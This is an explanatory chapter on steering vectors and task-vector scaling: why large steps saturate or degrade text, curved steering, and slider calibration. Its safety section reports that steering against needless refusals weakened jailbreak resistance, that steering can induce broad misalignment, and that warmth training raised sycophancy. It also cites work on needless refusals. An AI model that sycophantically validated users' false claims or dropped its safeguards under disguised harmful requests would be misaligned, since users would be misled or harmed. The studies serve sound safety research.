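A larger weight change does not always give an image classifier more of what training taught. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image model CLIP on eight tasks, including recognizing traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of car. They then scaled each task vector by factors from 0 to 3.

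Shrinking the vector was harmless over a broad range and sometimes improved accuracy slightly, but stretching it lowered accuracy. At three times the original length, all eight classifiers did worse than CLIP had done before any fine-tuning on the task. The original model averaged 47%, and the fine-tuned ones averaged 90%. A larger version of CLIP showed a similar trend.

This is less surprising for accuracy than it would be for politeness or speed. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to give as many correct answers as possible, so a classifier at λ = 1 is already close to the best that this direction offers, and there is no reason to expect a larger λ to improve it. A model trained on moderately polite replies has also matched its examples at λ = 1, but politer replies exist, and a larger λ might produce some of them. The classifiers are still a warning for the library, because its model also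 has to give the right closing time, and its facts could get worse as its replies become politer.

How far a given coefficient moves the weights also depends on the length of the task vector. When Yoshida and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the task vectors became five to seven times as long after the same number of steps. A coefficient of 3 on one of the shorter vectors therefore moves the weights less than a coefficient of 1 on one of the longer ones. The longer vectors still gave good classifiers, with accuracy on the task concerned only about 5 percentage points lower, judging by the averages that Yoshida and colleagues report. Distance from the original model therefore can't be the whole problem. Scaling also continues in a straight line, without the corrections that training makes at every step.

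### Sliders for images

Image generators can have sliders for traits such as age or smiling. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. One established method, Concept Sliders, trains a small set of extra weights for each trait. The user multiplies these weights by the slider's setting and adds the result to the model's weights, much as with a task vector.

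Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, get a similar effect without training. At each step, they run the model with three prompts and combine its estimates of the noise, written ε:

ε = ε(base) + η · [ε(positive) − ε(negative)]

For a slider that controls a car's condition, the base prompt might be "a car", the positive prompt "brand new" and the negative prompt "wrecked". The setting η can be positive or negative. The first few steps use only the base prompt, which sets the general picture before the slider takes effect. The formula has the same structure as the one for Zhang, Liu and colleagues' text slider, but uses noise estimates instead of word probabilities.

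Ezra and colleagues argue that a good slider needs three separate properties:

- Range is how much of the trait the slider covers. One age slider might go from childhood to over 100, while another never gets past a look of 70 or 80. They measure it with a model that scores how well an image matches a text, as the change in that score from one end of the slider to the other.
- Smoothness is how evenly the trait changes in between. They take the gaps in the matching score between neighboring settings and compute their standard deviation, so a lower number is better.
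- Preservation is how well the rest of the image survives, such as the identity of the face. They measure the average visual difference from the unedited image, and again lower is better.

A slider can do well on one of range, smoothness and image preservation while doing badly on another. For example, a slider whose seven settings produced faces aged 20, 21, 23, 60, 96, 98 and 99 would have excellent range, but most of the change would happen in two jumps. A slider that does nothing preserves the image perfectly but has no range. In tests on ten image traits, Prompt-to-Prompt was the smoothest of the five methods, but it had only a fifth of FreeSliders' range and the worst preservation. The standard score in earlier work compares the edited image with the original at one setting, and Ezra and colleagues show cases where it gave a higher score to a slider with abrupt jumps than to a visibly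 better one.

Range corresponds to concept expression, and preservation is a check on off-target effects, but neither is quite the same as output quality. A large difference from the original isn't always a fault. Ezra and colleagues point out that turning a person into a demon has to change the face a lot.

### Finding where a slider should end

Earlier tests of Concept Sliders used settings from −3 to 3 for every trait. Ezra and colleagues found that traits respond at widely different settings, so this interval can miss much or all of a slider's useful range. In their smile example, the useful range extends to 8. A test that stops at 3 would cover less than half of that range and could easily make the slider seem weak.

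They propose an automatic procedure for choosing the settings. It begins by generating images at η = 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and at the corresponding negative values. For each setting it divides the matching score for the trait, a, by the visual difference from the original image, d. The largest setting at which a/d is still above a threshold, normally 1, becomes the end of the slider. Dividing by d is necessary because a badly degraded image can still get a high matching score. The following numbers are invented:

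| η | Matching score a | Difference d | a/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.86 |

The procedure would end this slider at 8. It finds the point beyond which the image changes too much for the amount of the trait it shows. Ezra and colleagues call this the saturation point, although the trait in the example is still growing between 8 and 16. Users can move the threshold if a trait requires larger changes. The tested settings double each time, so the procedure doesn't show whether 10 or 12 would have been acceptable.

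The procedure then respaces the settings, because equal steps in η rarely give equal steps in the trait. It fits a smooth rising curve to the matching scores and uses the curve to find the η that gives each level of the trait. If the smile reaches half its full strength only at η = 6, the middle of the slider will correspond to 6 instead of 4.

Ezra and colleagues combine the three measures into an overall score, range / (1 + preservation) + (1 − smoothness), where a high value is best. The table shows the score with default settings and with the automatic ones:

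| Method | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSliders | 3.04 → 3.56 | 2.48 → 2.70 | 1.83 → 2.58 |
| Concept Sliders | 2.26 → 3.11 | 2.28 → 2.29 | 1.82 → 2.20 |

The procedure helped in every case, by anywhere from under 1% to 41%. The paper describes the gains for images and audio as nearly twofold, but its figures don't support that.

The overall score also favors sliders with a wide range. For images, range accounts for about 80% of FreeSliders' 3.56 points, and preservation makes almost no difference. The same kind of matching score both sets the end of the slider and measures its range, much as the Beaufort study used one probe to choose passages and to grade them. People who looked at the images might prefer a different end point.

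The procedure uses 30 images at each of 13 settings, or 390 images per trait. This took 31 minutes in Ezra and colleagues' tests, compared with 22 minutes to train a Concept Slider. A designer who uses the same slider every day would probably find that worthwhile, but it is a long wait for someone who wants to edit one picture.

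## Why large steps fail and what extends the usable range

Scaling up a steering vector or a weight change tends to strengthen the behavior at first and then make the text worse. The leading explanation is that scaling too far moves the model's activations off the activation manifold, the region that ordinary inputs produce. During training, the later layers only had to process activations from that region, so their response to activations far outside it is largely arbitrary.

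The manifold is often curved, so a straight step can leave it early. Similarly, a laser beam that starts level at the seashore is about 8 meters higher above the water after 10 kilometers, and the gap grows with the square of the distance.

The manifold can extend beyond the range of the training examples. The library's examples stop at 5, but the model has also learned from a vast amount of other text, some of it surely more courteous than any library reply. A 7 may therefore still lie inside the manifold, where a better route could reach it. But if no ordinary text is that polite, no route along the manifold can reach a 7.

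### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn this explanation into a formula in *Why Steering Works*. They first show why weight changes and steering vectors behave alike. A layer multiplies its input h by a table of weights W. If the user adds m times a weight change ΔW, the layer's output shifts by m·ΔW·h. Adding a steering vector v at strength m shifts the output by m·v. Both shifts are proportional to m, but the shift from the weight change also depends on the input.

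To measure the effect, they take pairs of answers to the same question, one with the concept and one without. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to these two answers:

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose the library's model gives a polite answer a probability of 0.02 and a curt one 0.06. The preference is −1.10 and the utility is −2.44. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.01, the preference rises to 1.10, but the utility falls to −3.18 because the combined probability of the two answers has dropped from 0.08 to 0.04.

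These measures don't require a judge, but they can miss successful extrapolation. A reply more polite than the polite answer in the pair counts toward neither answer's probability. If steering made such replies more common, the utility would fall even though the steering had worked.

### How the formula works

Xu and colleagues assume that the later layers handle an activation less reliably the farther it is from the manifold. They express this as a validity factor D(m), which is 1 at best and falls toward 0. For positive strengths it is

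D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the line of steered activations meets the manifold, L sets how far the activation can go before validity drops much, and p sets how fast it drops after that. Negative strengths have three constants of their own. The two responses are then

preference log-odds = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

utility log-odds = β′ · D(m) + b′

In this formula, α is the preference gained per unit of steering strength, not the strength itself. β is the preference already present in the activation, and b is an offset.

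In the linear stage, m is small, D is close to 1, and the preference grows linearly with m, which matches the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to moderate strengths. In the transitional stage, D falls enough to offset much of the growth, and in the last stage the preference curve is flat. The utility has no αm term, so it peaks near zero strength, declines on both sides and then levels off.

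What happens after the linear stage depends on p. The table uses invented constants (α = 1, L = 25 and all others 0):

| Strength m | Preference, p = 0.25 | Preference, p = 0.5 | Preference, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 3.54 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 6.69 | 4.47 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 9.85 | 4.85 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 15.77 | 4.98 | 0.50 |

At a strength of 1, the columns are almost identical. By 50, one preference is still growing, one has leveled off near 5, and one has lost most of its gain. The formula can produce any of these outcomes, and it is hard to tell from weak steering which one will follow.

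### Why a good fit is not proof

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to results from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from *AxBench*. They tested steering vectors, changes to the weights of one layer, and LoRA, a weight change built from two small tables of numbers. R², the share of the variation a curve explains, was at least 0.96 for utility and mostly above 0.95 for preference, where the lowest value was 0.83.

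The preference curve has nine adjustable constants, though, and many smooth curves would fit it well. Xu and colleagues also never measure how far an activation is from the manifold. They infer D from the results it is meant to explain, so any damage that grows with strength would look like falling validity. Normalization could also explain the flat stage, because it makes the output stop changing at extreme strength whatever the shape of the manifold.

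The formulas also use separate decay factors for preference and utility, although both decays are supposed to come from the same departure from the manifold. A harder test would fit D to utility and use it to predict preference, or fit the curve to weak steering and use it to predict strong steering.

Xu and colleagues tested whether curves fitted to one set of questions predicted the results for another set at the same strengths. For steering vectors on the *AxBench* concepts, R² for preference was between 0.65 and 0.80. For single-layer weight changes, it ranged from −1.16 to −12.03, where a negative value means the curve predicts worse than a flat line at the average. When they refitted the constants to the new questions, R² rose to 0.95 or more. So the formula can describe nearly all of these curves, but its constants may hold for only one set of questions. Each concept had only eight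 test questions, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

Steering slightly in either direction sometimes raised the utility instead of lowering it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold.

### Moving activations back

A more direct test is to return a steered activation to the manifold and see whether the text recovers. Luo, Feng and colleagues did this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), using a diffusion model that removes noise from activations instead of images. They trained it on one billion activations that Llama models computed for web text. To repair a steered activation, they mix it half and half with noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should resemble an ordinary activation but keep most of the steered meaning.

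The repair was tested on 500 steering directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with another language model as judge. With the repair, the text showed more of the concept at the same level of fluency. In one example, the model was supposed to write about scientific testing methods. It kept repeating "the determination of the method" without the repair, but wrote a grammatical sentence about official testing methods with it.

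The repair also helped with three personality traits. For the evil trait, text steered at strength 3 with the repair was as fluent as text steered at strength 2 without it. Both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, so this comparison is between texts that were already poor.

In a smaller Llama model, diffusion models trained with more compute imitated real activations better and improved steering more. We'd expect this if leaving the manifold causes the damage, and it is stronger evidence than a well-fitting curve. It doesn't show that leaving the manifold causes all of the damage, because the noise may also weaken the push.

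### Straight and curved steps between known values

Researchers can look for curvature when a concept has values in a known order. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of random whole numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean between 300 and 700 that varied from list to list. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number followed nearly the same bell curve as the list. The activations for the different means lay along a smooth curve.

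The researchers then pushed the model from a mean of 300 toward 700, using the difference between the average activations for those two means. The predicted mean rose, but by the time it reached 500, the predictions were spread much more widely than the numbers in any list. When they instead moved the activation along a curve fitted through the averages, the mean rose and the spread stayed close to 100.

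The wide spread along the straight path may reflect something like uncertainty rather than a broken model. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to 700 partway through, the unsteered model's predictions also widened, then narrowed again. The wide spread is still an off-target effect, since the push was meant to change only the mean.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell neighboring means apart. A classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 did progressively worse on pairs farther up the scale. This is the study's closest test of extrapolation, and it suggests that a direction learned at one end of a scale becomes less valid with distance. The researchers built another curved method from a family of such classifiers covering the whole range up to 700, but it kept the spread steady only from about 300 to 500.

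Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a curve through the averages, which forms a loop for the days of the week. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between two days, either along the curve or along a straight line. The answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbors along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any one day.

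They repeated this with months, letters and ages. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering, so lower is better:

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The agreement is imperfect, especially for ages, but the evidence for the geometry comes from two separate measurements.

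All of these paths run between values for which the researchers already had activations, so the experiments test interpolation. They also use concepts, such as weekdays, whose values are single words or numbers. Politeness is more like sycophancy, an abstract trait, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave such traits to future work.

### Past the last point of the curve

The days of the week lie on a closed loop, so steering past Sunday leads to Monday. Ages and letters lie on an open curve, so the result of steering past the last example depends on how the curve continues. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes the curve for these two tasks as a natural cubic spline, a chain of smooth pieces that stops bending at its ends, and notes that the method is undefined away from the curve. Such a spline is usually extended with a straight line in the direction of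 its last piece, so beyond the last example, curved steering would become straight steering again.

Following the curve through the examples would at least start in a better direction than following a straight line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five politeness levels lie 15° apart on a circle of radius 10, and that levels 6 and 7 continue around it. If we extend the straight line from level 1 through level 5, we miss level 7 by 3.9. If we instead continue in the direction of the curve at level 5, we miss it by 1.4. The straight line misses level 3, in the middle of the examples, by only 1.3.

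This advantage depends on the curve bending gently after level 5. If it turned sharply there, both guesses could be far off, and the examples would not show it. A fitted curve has the same weakness as the scoring functions that agreed on every example and then diverged.

Oozeer and colleagues propose a method that is defined at every point in activation space. They train a network to place activations close together when those activations lead to similar outputs, then find the shortest path under that distance. The method needs no labels on individual prompts. Past the known examples, though, the network has to extrapolate the distances, and the tests again covered only paths between known answers. The paths gave more natural outputs than the earlier methods for weekdays and months but less natural ones for letters and ages. The comparison is uneven because the new method replaced all 4,096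 numbers in the activation, while the others replaced only a 64-dimensional part.

### Failures with other causes

Leaving the manifold can explain gibberish, but not fluent replies that change in the wrong way, such as by becoming too agreeable as well as more polite. These replies are ordinary text, so their activations may never leave the manifold. The remedy is to change the examples, for instance by adding polite replies that correct a visitor.

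Curved steering can help change one trait without changing another if the two are separate to begin with. Wurgaft and colleagues had a model learn a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt, then moved the activation along one axis of the grid. When the path followed the fitted surface, the position along the other axis hardly changed. The straight path again jumped between locations.

Some behaviors have no consistent direction in the model's activations. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. When the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and shifted fewer answers the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behavior barely overlapped along the steering vector.

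More examples solve only part of this problem. For most behaviors, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, though this slightly overstates the agreement because the 150 were drawn from the same 500. Extra pairs reduce the random error in a vector, but if the pairs really point in different directions, adding more only gives a more precise average of those directions. Braun also made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

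Prompts also differ in how much steering they need. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed why the best strength is lower for a cheerful prompt. Using one strength for all prompts therefore makes a vector look worse than it is. Suppose that half of the library's questions get replies with a politeness score of 90 at strength 2 and 50 at strength 6, and the scores are reversed for the other half. Either strength gives an average of 70. Choosing the better strength for each question raises the average to 90, but it doesn't make any reply more polite than the vector could already make it.

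These causes can add to one another. For example, a vector with a large random error probably leaves the manifold sooner than a precise one.

### Remedies that limit the damage

Several methods reduce the harm from asking for too much. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines three safeguards: restoring the activation to its original length, keeping the amount of the concept within a fixed interval, and making recently used words less likely. The safeguards helped consistently enough that the researchers left them on by default. The fixed interval works much like the conservative penalty for agents, because any request above the upper limit has the same effect as one at the limit. Discouraging repeated words may only remove a symptom, since it leaves the activation unchanged.

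*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) adapts the steering strength to each prompt. Its method computes a concept vector for the prompt, compares it with the steering vector, and draws the strength from a probability distribution that depends on their similarity. This is meant to avoid strengths that have no effect on a particular prompt, destroy its meaning or push it the wrong way. It should bring more prompts to the level the vector can already produce, rather than raise that level.

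Steering strength can also vary while the model writes. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) does this in diffusion language models, which refine many words over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. In the clearest result among its four models, the adaptive schedule steered at least as strongly as a uniform one and had lower perplexity.

### Remedies that reach higher levels

A remedy extends the usable range only if it raises the highest level of the behavior the model can reach while its text stays acceptable. The studies so far compare this level with the one reached by another steering method, not with the strongest training example. The library could make the comparison with training examples by building a vector from replies rated 1 to 4 and asking people whether the steered replies are as polite as real replies rated 5.

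In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested curved steering on behaviors that resemble politeness more than weekdays do. Their method converts activations into new coordinates built from squares or cubes of the original ones, takes a straight step there, and converts the result back, which gives a curved path among the original activations. In artificial data with adjustable curvature, straight and curved steps did about equally well when the curvature was low. When it was high, straight steps ended up far from the data, while curved ones stayed close.

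The results for two small language models were mixed. The first four rows show the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the target behavior on multiple-choice questions. The last four show the increase in a judge's score, out of 100, for written replies.

| Behavior | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
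| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curved steering won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, often by a wide margin. For written replies it won three, tied one and lost four. On rudeness, the trait closest to the library's, one method won clearly in Llama and the other won clearly in Phi. Only the multiple-choice results support the paper's claim that curved steering is consistently better.

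Straight steering, the baseline, may have had very small effects in Phi because it didn't move far enough. A strength of 10 in the new coordinates is not the same distance as a strength of 10 in the old ones. The scores for written replies measure only the trait, so they can't show whether the curved method preserved the quality of the text better.

Raval and colleagues suggest that curved steering might help even without moving the activation further. Within one behavior, different groups of examples had different best directions, and a single vector can only be a compromise between them. The curved method adjusts both direction and distance to where the activation starts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) similarly uses a trained network to move the activation in several small steps, each in a new direction, guided by a written description of the concept.

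SPLIT, the training method that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps the straight step but looks for a better direction. With L₊ = −log P₊ and L₋ = −log P₋ for the paired answers, it minimizes

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects the utility. The last term adds a penalty until the preference log-odds, L₋ − L₊, reaches the margin θ. The required gap in Parikh and Grauman's ranking method works the same way. The constants λ and γ set the balance between utility and preference.

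The table compares SPLIT with the difference between means and with RePS, an earlier training method, on the ten *AxBench* concepts. Scores run from 0 to 2, and the overall score also includes fluency and instruction following.

| Steering vector | Gemma, concept | Gemma, overall | Qwen, concept | Qwen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| RePS | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
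| SPLIT | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.65 |

Training the vector made a large difference, much larger than choosing SPLIT over RePS did. Qwen's overall scores with the two methods are practically the same, given that the test had only 80 questions. SPLIT improved the concept score for weight changes in both models, but its overall score for single-layer changes in Gemma was slightly below RePS's.

SPLIT thus produced more of the concept without a clear loss of quality. But Xu and colleagues tested it at preset strengths and report one score per method, rather than showing how the score changes with strength. A higher average could mean that more replies got the full 2 points, even if no reply went further than before.

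*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) gives the clearest report of a higher peak, which came from changing the model itself. It describes a language model with built-in layers that keep only the strongest of many features. If steering adds something that resembles no normal feature, these layers can discard it before it spreads. As the steering strength rose, the concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for a model without such layers, and fluency fell more slowly. The library couldn't add these layers to a model it already uses, because they are part of the model's design.

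## Consequences for safety

Suppose the library adds a second control, for caution. A cautious reply includes a warning when the model is unsure and a referral to a librarian when a mistake could do harm. The training examples again range from 1 to 5, but the staff set the control to 9 because visitors have begun to ask about medicines.

### A caution setting that stops working

If caution stops increasing at level 5, replies at level 9 still read well, so the staff have no reason to suspect a problem and may drop another precaution, such as checking medical replies by hand. That would make the library less safe overall, even though the model is as safe as it was at level 5.

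Models often show less of a behavior than was requested. Kim and Khalid's model fell far short of the tone they requested, and several of Tabach's stronger words had no effect near the top of the scale. Users can notice a shortfall in tone from a single reply, but a shortfall in caution is harder to notice because caution matters in only a few replies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model refers 2% of medical questions to a librarian at level 5 and should refer 6% at level 9. A staff member reads 20 replies to medical questions at level 9. The chance of seeing no referrals is 29% if the control works and 67% if it has saturated and the rate is still 2%. Twenty replies are therefore too few to tell whether the control works, and few users would read more.

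### More caution with less competence

Making a model more cautious can also make it worse at the task that needs care. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, toward refusing unsafe requests. The steered model also refused more safe requests, and it scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It refused none of the questions in the recall and reasoning tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

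The library's model would then give more wrong answers about medicines, even though staff had set it to be careful on that topic. If the wrong answers also sounded careful, visitors might trust them more.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering can make a model misbehave across many unrelated topics. It also reports that very strong steering mostly produces broken text, so a low count of harmful replies at high strength doesn't mean the model has become safe.

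### A safeguard that fails only under attack

A control can have its intended effect without degrading the text and still weaken some other behavior. Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied this problem for needless refusals in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes also refuse harmless ones, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can make a model more willing to answer such questions, but it might also make it more willing to answer harmful ones.

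Goyal and Daumé call it specificity when steering changes only the intended behavior, and they test it in three ways:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive. They measured fluency, general knowledge and mathematics.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviors survive. Here, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviors also survive unfamiliar conditions. Here, the model should still refuse when a harmful request comes with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training.

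They steered four models with five methods, using 256 training examples. For the last test, they combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, rated the safety of the replies. The table shows each model's scores before steering and the range across the five methods afterwards. Safety scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
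|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 88–94% | 97 → 87–98 | 55 → 25–36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 88–94% | 88 → 85–93 | 60 → 42–55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 84–100% | 95 → 87–96 | 92 → 77–84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72–81% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44–50 |

Every method reduced needless refusals on harmless requests like those used in training, as the table shows. On a second, harder set, four of the methods reduced them in every model, but the fifth, which trains the steering vector directly on helpful replies, made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more often and Qwen slightly more often. The models mostly remained safe on plain harmful requests. They also kept their general abilities, except that the fifth method cut Qwen's score for general knowledge from 62% to 33%. But safety against jailbreaks fell with every method in every model. The paper gives the fall in Llama 3.1 8B as between 35% and 55% of the starting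 score, which was 55.

These results come from versions of the methods that were meant to protect the safeguard. Four included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the fifth removed the part of the steering direction that overlapped with proper refusals. Versions without these precautions gave similar results.

The researchers also chose each steering strength so that the model would refuse plain harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. This tuning partly explains the good scores on plain requests, but it did not include jailbreaks.

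One proposed explanation is based on the models' activations. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, and in a plot of Qwen's activations, the disguised requests lay much closer to the harmless ones. Steering that makes a model more willing to answer requests in that region would therefore make it more willing to answer the disguised ones too. The plot shows only two dimensions of the activations, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

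Methods that reduced needless refusals more also tended to weaken protection more. This suggests a trade-off, but Goyal and Daumé report only one strength per method, so their results don't show how the loss grows as a user turns the control up. They also studied only one task, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Tuning against known jailbreaks might help, though they warn that the benefit may not extend to new ones.

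Few researchers had looked for this kind of damage. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, two included a test of a related behavior, and none tested it under attack.

### Side effects at moderate settings

A control can have off-target effects even within the range where text quality holds. In its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic steered 29 features connected with social bias and politics. Some off-target effects appeared inside the "sweet spot" for steering, from −5 to 5.

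Moving a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. Steering a feature that was active in texts opposed to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while steering a feature about immigration itself changed it by 4.

A feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, which need not match what the feature does when someone turns it up. The label is therefore weak evidence of the feature's effect. Some side effects were welcome. Turning up the features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to lower all nine kinds of bias tested, with at most a slight loss of accuracy.

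Anthropic also tried prompts in a small comparison and found side effects of similar size, so an operator can't avoid the problem by replacing a steering vector with an instruction.

### Warmer replies with more errors

The closest evidence on the library's politeness control comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

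The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points.

The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. A library visitor who writes "I've had an awful day, and I think you're open until eight" when the library closes earlier does both, and most needs a friendly correction.

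The usual tests mostly did not detect the problem. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Training itself did not cause the higher error rates. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in a prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

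The definition of warmth may explain part of the result, because it included "validating language", and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also validate their claims. If so, the remedy is better training examples, as it would be for a politeness vector that also contains agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm replies that disagree honestly, such as those of skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this.

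The study also compares only two points on the scale. Warmth rose during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, and the researchers measured errors after the second pass. We don't know whether errors kept rising after warmth stopped rising. If they did, users who asked for still more warmth would have got a less accurate model that was no warmer.

### Personality settings in products

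OpenAI added controls of this kind to ChatGPT in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Users can choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and the use of headers and lists, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026).

Limiting each setting to three positions is sensible because users can't request a value like 9. But the settings work alongside a chosen personality, the user's written instructions and saved memories. A user can select More warmth, choose a warm personality and write "be as warm as you can". The four characteristics alone allow 81 combinations, and testing each setting separately would miss any problem caused by combining them.

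According to OpenAI's page, users can "keep the same capabilities" while adjusting the style. The page includes no test results to support this and no limits beyond the three positions. It adds that replies should keep the same length and completeness when users choose less warmth, but it has no such line for more warmth. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, more warmth was the change that reduced accuracy.

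Ibrahim and colleagues trained their own models, so their results don't show that ChatGPT's warmth setting causes errors. OpenAI may use a different method and may have run tests that the page doesn't mention. But OpenAI once reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy, so the risk is not hypothetical. A user who relies on the setting for medical questions would need to know the error rate with "More" selected.

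### Is graceful saturation a good thing?

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately trained agents to fall back on their best known behavior when a target was too high. There are good reasons to design a language model the same way. No training example shows what a 9 should look like, so it is reasonable for the model to give the best reply it has learned. This also protects people who didn't choose the setting. If a staff member enters 50 by mistake, visitors still get polite and accurate replies.

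The argument against saturation is that the request fails without anyone noticing. If the model produced gibberish at a setting of 9, the staff would at least turn the control down, but when its behavior saturates, they may believe the higher setting has made it safer and plan around that.

Output quality and related behaviors can also keep changing after the requested behavior has leveled off, and saturation is graceful only if they have stopped changing too. In the three-word example from the theory of steering, one word came to dominate the output after the total share of joyful words had leveled off. A control that keeps pushing the model past the point where the behavior levels off doesn't guarantee graceful saturation, but a hard cap does, because the model receives the same setting for a 9 as for a 5.

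On balance, saturation seems better than degradation, provided that the system reports it. How much detail the report needs depends on whether anyone relies on the setting. Users don't need a warning when emoji use has reached its maximum, but someone who sets caution to 9 needs to know that the model's caution has leveled off, because the extra protection has to come from somewhere else, such as a librarian.

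A warning is useless if another program sets the control and nobody reads the message. In that case, rejecting the value is probably safer, because someone then has to decide what to do.

### Exaggerating a difference to find rare faults

Going past the training range can also improve safety. Suppose training has given a model a fault that appears once in 10,000 replies. An ordinary test will probably miss it. Even if a test of 2,000 replies finds no faults, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 700.

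Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes making such faults more common by exaggerating what training changed. At each step, the method computes the score of every possible next token with the model from before training and with the model from after it. It then uses

new score = score after + α · (score after − score before)

With α = 0.3, the scores move 1.3 times as far from the old model's scores as training moved them. This is the same extrapolation as scaling a weight change, but applied to the model's output instead of its weights.

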